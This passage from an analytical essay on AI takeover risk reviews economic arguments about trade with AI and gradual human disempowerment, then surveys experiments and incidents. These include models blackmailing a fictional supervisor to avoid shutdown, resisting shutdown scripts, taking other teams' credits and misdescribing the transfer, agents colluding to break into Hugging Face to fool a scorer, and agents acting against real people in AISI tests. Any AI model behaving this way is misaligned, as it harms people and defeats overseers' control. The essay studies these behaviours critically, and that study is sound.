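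Mistrust could also prevent peace. Suppose trade would eventually bring each side 6,000, and an AI system thinks there is an even chance that people will attack. It can expect 3,000 from trading, since it gets nothing if people attack. It can also expect 3,000 from attacking, the average of 1,000 if people attack too and 5,000 if they don't. If it thinks people are any more likely to attack, it does better by attacking. Contract rights still help, because without them it would do better by attacking even if it trusted people completely.

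As evidence that trade encourages peace, Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities, which found less religious conflict today where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who had the opportunity to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But both studies are about people, whose abilities differ much less from each other's than from those an advanced AI system would have. The East India Company is a less encouraging example, because it conquered much of India even though it could trade, own property and go to court.

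Salib and Goldstein also note that their result requires trade to continue without a known end. If both sides knew when it would stop, each would expect the other to attack then and would want to attack first. Such an end could come when people have nothing left to sell.

### Labour that is worth less than land

Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage may leave people with something to sell even after AI systems become better at every task. An AI system's time could become so valuable that it would gain by paying people to do its less valuable work, just as the surgeon gained by leaving the typing to her secretary.

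Suppose an AI copy can design 100 circuits in an hour or inspect 50 solar panels. A woman can design one circuit in an hour or inspect five panels. The AI is far better at both tasks, but if she inspects five panels, she saves it six minutes, enough to design 10 circuits. Both gain if it pays her less than the value of those 10 circuits and more than the value of the one circuit she could have designed herself.

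However, she also needs land and energy to live. Suppose the land and energy she uses for each hour of work could run another copy of the AI for half an hour, long enough to design 50 circuits. The AI would then gain less than 10 circuits by hiring her for that hour and 50 by taking her land and energy. Both sides still gain more by trading than by ignoring each other, but the AI would gain even more by robbing her, unless robbing her led to other losses worth more than 40 circuits.

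The AI's ability to copy itself makes this problem worse. It hires her because its own time is limited, but with more energy and computers it could run more copies and have more time. The resources she uses could give it much more time than her labour saves.

The law could protect her if she owns her land and courts enforce her rights. She could then live on it, or charge the AI up to 50 circuits' worth of rent for every hour of use, without needing a job. But an AI that could safely ignore the law would gain by doing so, and her labour would be worth less than her land. Salib and Goldstein concede that trade in resources alone protects people only until those resources have changed hands.

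### Disempowerment without a takeover

People could also lose control of these resources without anyone robbing them or planning to take over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to take part in them. If AI systems replaced people in enough roles, these institutions could stop serving people even if no AI system sought power.

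In the United States, workers have received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because someone needs their work. Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in armies and run the administration, which has given even some autocracies a reason to educate their citizens. An ideology that destroyed the communities that believed in it would usually die out with them, but it might survive if AI systems could keep spreading it.

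Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken this dependence on people. A company that lets AI systems make decisions quickly could outcompete one that has people check every decision. Companies also have to pay payroll taxes and follow labour laws when they employ people, but few comparable rules apply to AI systems. If people expect AI to replace a profession, they have less reason to train for it, so companies come to rely on AI even more.

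Each change can make the others harder to resist. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. All of this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

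In the milder version, people remain rich but lose their influence. They might live on shares or a basic income while a growing part of the economy serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence in modern states.

In the more extreme version, people can't afford the land and energy they need. Suppose a woman has an income of 20,000 dollars a year and spends 12,000 on food and housing. Her income grows by 5 per cent a year, but AI companies compete for the same land and energy, so the price of her food and housing rises by 10 per cent a year. After 11 years she can no longer afford them, even though her income has risen by about 70 per cent and nobody has broken a contract or taken her property.

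*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. According to the paper, managing this risk depends largely on how society integrates AI and makes sure that people's needs are met.

### Would people let this happen?

The scenario might not happen if human labour stayed valuable, which Salib and Goldstein consider possible but not certain. It also might not happen if ordinary people continued to own enough of the economy and could still direct it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owners could closely oversee AI labour, because it would be too fast, complex and extensive.

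Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, which is that the scenario includes only feedback that makes the problem worse and leaves out opposition that could slow or reverse it. In his view, people react to what they believe is happening as well as to what is happening. A healthy bank can fail if customers withdraw their money because they believe it is about to fail. Similarly, people who expected AI to leave them powerless might organise against it long before it did.

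This objection has some force, because past technologies have often led people to demand new laws or refuse to cooperate. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to overcome such opposition. People would also lose some of their means of resisting. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so it would no longer work once AI systems could do their jobs.

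People would therefore have to act while employers and governments still needed them, which may be before the danger is obvious. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Workers might see little reason to object while their wages are rising, even though their objections would have the most effect then.

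Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause sudden social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity. His criticism is a reason to doubt that people would lose control quietly. But he doesn't claim that opposition would keep people safe, and a major conflict over AI could still end badly for them.

### A case that neither argument covers

Gradual disempowerment could happen without any AI system pursuing power, so instrumental convergence can't settle whether it will. Companies could replace their workers and governments could stop needing their citizens even if Thorstad is right that the leading arguments don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. If almost every AI agent would find power useful, we would still need to know how far AI will replace human labour and how people and governments will respond.

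The objection from countries doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require anyone to attempt a takeover. The countries and companies in Barnett's and Grace's comparisons have also always needed people's work, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what institutions would do if they could manage without it.

Governments that get most of their revenue from oil are perhaps the closest comparison, because they depend less on taxing their citizens. Political scientists disagree about whether this makes them less accountable. Norway remained a democracy after finding large amounts of oil in 1969, but it already had strong democratic institutions, and its government still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes.

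## Do today's AI systems seek power?

We can now observe AI agents directly instead of relying only on comparisons with countries and companies. These agents can use computers and work on a task for days, and researchers have seen some of them blackmail a fictional manager, sabotage a shutdown script and break into a real company's servers. How relevant this behavior is to AI takeover depends on what the agents were trying to achieve.

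Suppose a company asks an agent to book a train ticket, and the agent uses a colleague's password because its own account lacks permission. It has taken access that nobody gave it, but only to finish the job. If agents that booked tickets, checked invoices and translated letters all tended to take passwords, that would be evidence of convergence, because the same means would serve many different goals. If an agent collected every password in the company and kept them after booking the ticket, we might suspect it of seeking much more control than its task required.

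One agent stealing a password doesn't establish either Thorstad's Goal Pursuit or his Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The same behavior across many goals would support the first, but the second would need much more evidence. We also need to know that the agent took the password because it was useful. The agent might have misunderstood its instructions, or treated the situation as a story about a rogue AI and played that role. One way to check is to make the password useless and see whether agents still take it.

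### Blackmail and shutdown scripts

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of a fictional company. As Thorstad recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the model could work out from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers and published the results as *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

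These rates don't measure how often the models would blackmail someone in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to prevent the shutdown, and it found out about the affair just when the information was useful. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of runs when it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent when it stated that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model was knowingly acting out a story, although a model's statements about what it believes aren't always reliable.

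Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested shutdown more directly. Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message told the model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. If the model still answered later problems, the researchers counted it as resisting. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

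Instructions to comply greatly reduced resistance, but the effect varied by model. Resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When explicitly told to shut down even if this interrupted its work, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and he doesn't expect critics of the argument to deny that some future systems will too. He doubts we can infer much about catastrophes from this. Palisade studied a single task, and most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from a single model. Continuing the maths task would have harmed nobody, so the experiment can't show whether the agent would also have resisted shutdown if continuing would have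 killed people.

### Were the instructions unclear?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* offers a more mundane explanation of the shutdown results. The user had asked the model to finish the maths problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing them, and it was unclear which mattered more. The researchers tested this explanation by changing the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and running each version 1,000 times. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately requested the next problem, so even looking through some files first counted as a failure.

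| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown matters more than finishing the task | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the model has finished its task | 100% |

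OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time when given the clearest instructions. Gemini's written reasoning suggests that it was often unsure whether the shutdown was real. Doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge appeared in 33 per cent of its non-compliant runs without the advance warning and 89 per cent of those with it.

The explanation is incomplete, because Palisade had also tried to clarify its instructions, and some resistance remained when the DeepMind team used Palisade's wording in its own set-up. The team concluded that the models were so sensitive to wording that the experiment could not reliably measure a mild preference for survival. It considered the behaviour a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, rather than good evidence that models pursue their own agenda.

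A critic in the comments thought this missed why the experiment matters. The critic argued that a model can recognise that avoiding shutdown would help with its task and still comply because it gives instructions more weight. Developers could then prevent each harmful shortcut they thought of with an instruction, but they couldn't think of them all. Another participant replied that an agent that resists one shutdown to finish one task differs from one that training has led to preserve itself whenever it can. The experiment gave no evidence of the more general tendency. The critic thought this difference unimportant, because an agent that thought harder would notice that avoiding shutdown helps with many other tasks.

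The critic is right that instrumental convergence doesn't require a survival instinct. An agent that values staying switched on only as a means should stop resisting shutdown when it has finished its work, and all three models did. But the result is also mildly reassuring, because the models showed no sign of a goal that remained after the maths problems were finished, and an agent with only short-term goals has little reason to take over.

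### Lessons from a chimpanzee

In the 1970s several research teams reported that apes had learned to use sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace led one of these projects, with a chimpanzee called Nim. After studying videotapes of Nim with his teachers, Terrace concluded in 1979 that Nim had mostly been imitating and responding to them rather than forming sentences.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) see a similar danger in research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They argue that researchers studying apes attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They recommend that research on scheming avoid these faults.

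The criticism applies well to how people have used the blackmail case. A transcript in which a machine threatens a man with exposure is easy to remember, and words like "threatens" suggest a person with a plan. But the criticism isn't a reason to dismiss the behaviour, because a real blackmail email would do the recipient the same harm whether or not the agent that sent it had anything like a human motive. The motive matters for predicting what the agent will do in a different situation.

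Later work has tried to be more systematic. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier observations as isolated and often qualitative, and proposes looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. For example, a model might recommend replacing an old system with a better one, but argue against the same replacement when it is the old system. The facts about the two systems would be the same in both cases, so a consistent difference in the model's advice would suggest a bias.

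*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario with newer prompts for ethical reasoning, and also ran a scenario in which a model could send confidential files to a competitor. Every model clearly refused to send the files. In the blackmail scenario, the models either refused or seemed to be moving towards a refusal when their answers reached the length limit. This is better behaviour than Anthropic saw in 2025, but both scenarios had been public for about a year, and developers may have trained their models to recognise them. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less familiar scenarios.

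### Shortcuts in ordinary work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes a test that avoids many of these problems. Dung also made the argument about human disempowerment that Barnett criticised. In the test, AI agents did seven realistic office jobs on a computer, such as keeping a cloud service running within budget or submitting work before a deadline. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut. An agent could, for instance, take credits from another team's budget or tamper with the controls that were about to shut down its machine. The prompt didn't mention the shortcut, and nobody threatened to replace the agent.

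Ten models attempted each job under eight sets of conditions, three times each, which gave 1,680 runs. A program checked the final state of the computer to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so the main result didn't depend on anyone's reading of the agent's reasoning. Agents took it in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The rate varied a lot with the conditions, each of which covered 210 runs:

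| Conditions | Runs in which agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| The same, with success critical and existential language added | 1.4% |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| Rules allow the shortcut | 8.1% |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 0.5% |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the official procedure can't succeed | 17.6% |

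The two sets of conditions in which the rules allowed the shortcut are close to the test with the useless password. Agents hardly ever took the shortcut when it didn't help, which suggests that they took it partly because it was useful. Describing the stakes more dramatically had almost no effect, though it might have influenced a model that was just playing the part of a desperate machine. Making the job impossible to finish honestly had by far the largest effect.

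Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also audited the agents' actions and messages, which in 83 of the 86 cases supported the view that the shortcut was a means of completing the task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or another document that set out the limits before acting. GLM-5.1, which was 500 credits short, took exactly 500 from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort out the transfer later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same shortfall but reported it and left the job unfinished.

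A few agents also misdescribed what they had done. For example, a Gemini model called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". But the researchers found no sign of coherent strategic planning against users, and false descriptions don't by themselves show that an agent meant to deceive.

Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases of this behaviour, and three of the seven jobs accounted for 73. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in 168 runs each. This is good evidence that capable agents don't have to behave this way, but 168 runs can't rule out a rate that would matter in wide use. A model that took a shortcut in 1 per cent of runs, independently each time, would still have an 18 per cent chance of taking none in 168 runs.

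### Does training for results make it worse?

The critic in the DeepMind discussion expected instrumental reasoning to become stronger as developers used more reinforcement learning on long tasks. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looked for such a trend in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers had released copies from many stages of training. The model first learned to imitate good answers, and then to prefer better answers to worse ones. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems.

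The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 prompts, on topics such as evading shutdown, self-replication and pretending to share developers' aims. GPT-4o then judged whether each response contained the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts. It found this reasoning in 19 of the 76 responses after the imitation stage, 35 early in reinforcement learning and 9 at the end. In a preliminary comparison, the share for a larger version of the model also fell, from about 36 per cent after the imitation stage to 22 per cent at the end.

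The height of the peak is uncertain, because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the responses at that point. The two judges agreed on 88 per cent at the end, so the low final figure is more trustworthy. The result counts against the simple view that rewarding a model for success automatically makes it more inclined to seek power. But the experiment measured only what the model wrote, not what it did. Extra resources or a longer life also help a model little when its reward depends on solving one self-contained problem, whereas the critic was worried about training on long projects, where they would help.

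### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

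OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of security exercises. Each agent had to attack a test program using one specified weakness, but many of the programs couldn't be beaten that way. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but some of those with impossible exercises found a way to leave messages that others could read. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, appointed owners for shared projects and agreed on ways to veto each other's plans. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most were copies of an internal research model, and about 5 per cent were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

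The agents were trying to pass their exercises. They had already worked out how to get the required answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for it. They were looking for information at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer. In fact OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read those records, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. An AI system classified 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely.

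The agents' broader interest in infrastructure and credentials is the part of the incident closest to the convergence Bostrom described. Agents with different exercises sought the same things, and some reasoned that more general capabilities would help the whole group. But their interest in Hugging Face had limits. One leading coordinator was looking for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and its own exercise, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found none.

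The agents also did not put their own survival first. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their run or ruin their exercise, because the results would help the others. One gave up a very large remaining budget by volunteering after others urged it to. Many of these volunteers already thought they were likely to fail, so they may have felt they had little to lose. This fits Bostrom's remark that survival matters less to software that can copy itself, although the agents reasoned about helping their "peers" rather than about copies.

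Ethical concerns rarely stopped the agents. Of the 533 active on the message board during the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. Many recognised that they were outside the scope of their task, and one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But one agent decided not to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering. A handful thought about telling a human, but none did.

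The incident is hard to generalise from for several reasons. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some circumstances, and they may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. The investigators relied heavily on AI systems to search the records, and warn that these systems made mistakes. They also didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse. Even so, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". A commenter there suggested that the agents might simply have been trying very hard to complete the task, which made hiding information and influencing the evaluator useful. That seems to be the best reading of the evidence, but it is still an account of how instrumental reasoning can become dangerous.

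### AISI's 122 runs

Later the same month, AISI, whose researchers had warned against reading too much into anecdotes, had an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse for cyberattacks.

In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took what AISI counted as 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with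 others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

According to AISI, the agents did all this to complete their task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without exceeding the limits of the exercise. As in the office jobs and at Hugging Face, an apparently impossible task made agents more likely to break rules. But this doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

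AISI also can't be certain that the agents understood they were dealing with real people rather than characters in a test. The conditions were unusual, and most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. No agent tried to break out of the protected environment or attack AISI's own systems.

These two incidents also show how little we can infer from an agent's good behaviour in a short test. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had perfect records in the office jobs. Within months, newer models from the same two companies broke far more serious rules when they had harder tasks, more time and fewer safeguards.

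### What can this evidence tell us about takeover?

Controlled experiments and real incidents now provide strong evidence that some AI agents take access they shouldn't have, or resist interruption, to finish a task. The office jobs show that agents do this partly because it is useful for the task. The DeepMind results show that unclear instructions explain much of the resistance in one shutdown experiment, but unclear instructions can't explain why some agents recognised they were exceeding their task and carried on.

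The evidence that this holds across many goals is weaker. Agents have sought extra resources, access or running time while solving maths problems, managing budgets, deploying software and attacking test programs. But a few models and tasks account for most of the cases in the only broad survey. These agents may also have shared one final goal, to succeed at whatever task they were assigned, in which case researchers have studied a single goal in many settings. An agent that wanted decimals of pi for their own sake might behave differently.

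None of these studies found an agent that sought broad control over people. That alone is almost no evidence that agents lack such ambitions, because no current agent had a realistic chance of taking over, and an ambitious one would have had reason to wait. But the Hugging Face investigators could also read the agents' written reasoning, in about 1,300 records. The agents openly discussed cheating, evading security checks and faking evidence there, so if they had also planned to gain lasting power over people, we might expect some of those plans to appear too. The investigators reported none, which is some evidence that these agents had no such ambitions. The same finding would be much weaker evidence about a system that could keep its plans out of its written reasoning.

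Two of the restraints in Carlsmith's framework look less dependable after these incidents. Inhibitions rarely stopped these agents, and hundreds of copies worked together without being told to. The limited size of their goals seems to be the restraint that held. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits because it was 500 credits short, and the coordinator at Hugging Face stopped pursuing the attack when it no longer looked useful for its exercise.

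This restraint depends on the task. An agent might seek a great deal of power if its task were to make a company as profitable as possible over ten years and it treated the limits on its authority as the Hugging Face agents did. But we can't tell from a stolen budget or a four-day break-in how far such an agent would go. The agents in those cases had little to lose and mostly saw no honest way to finish their tasks, which may not be true of an agent with ten years to work.
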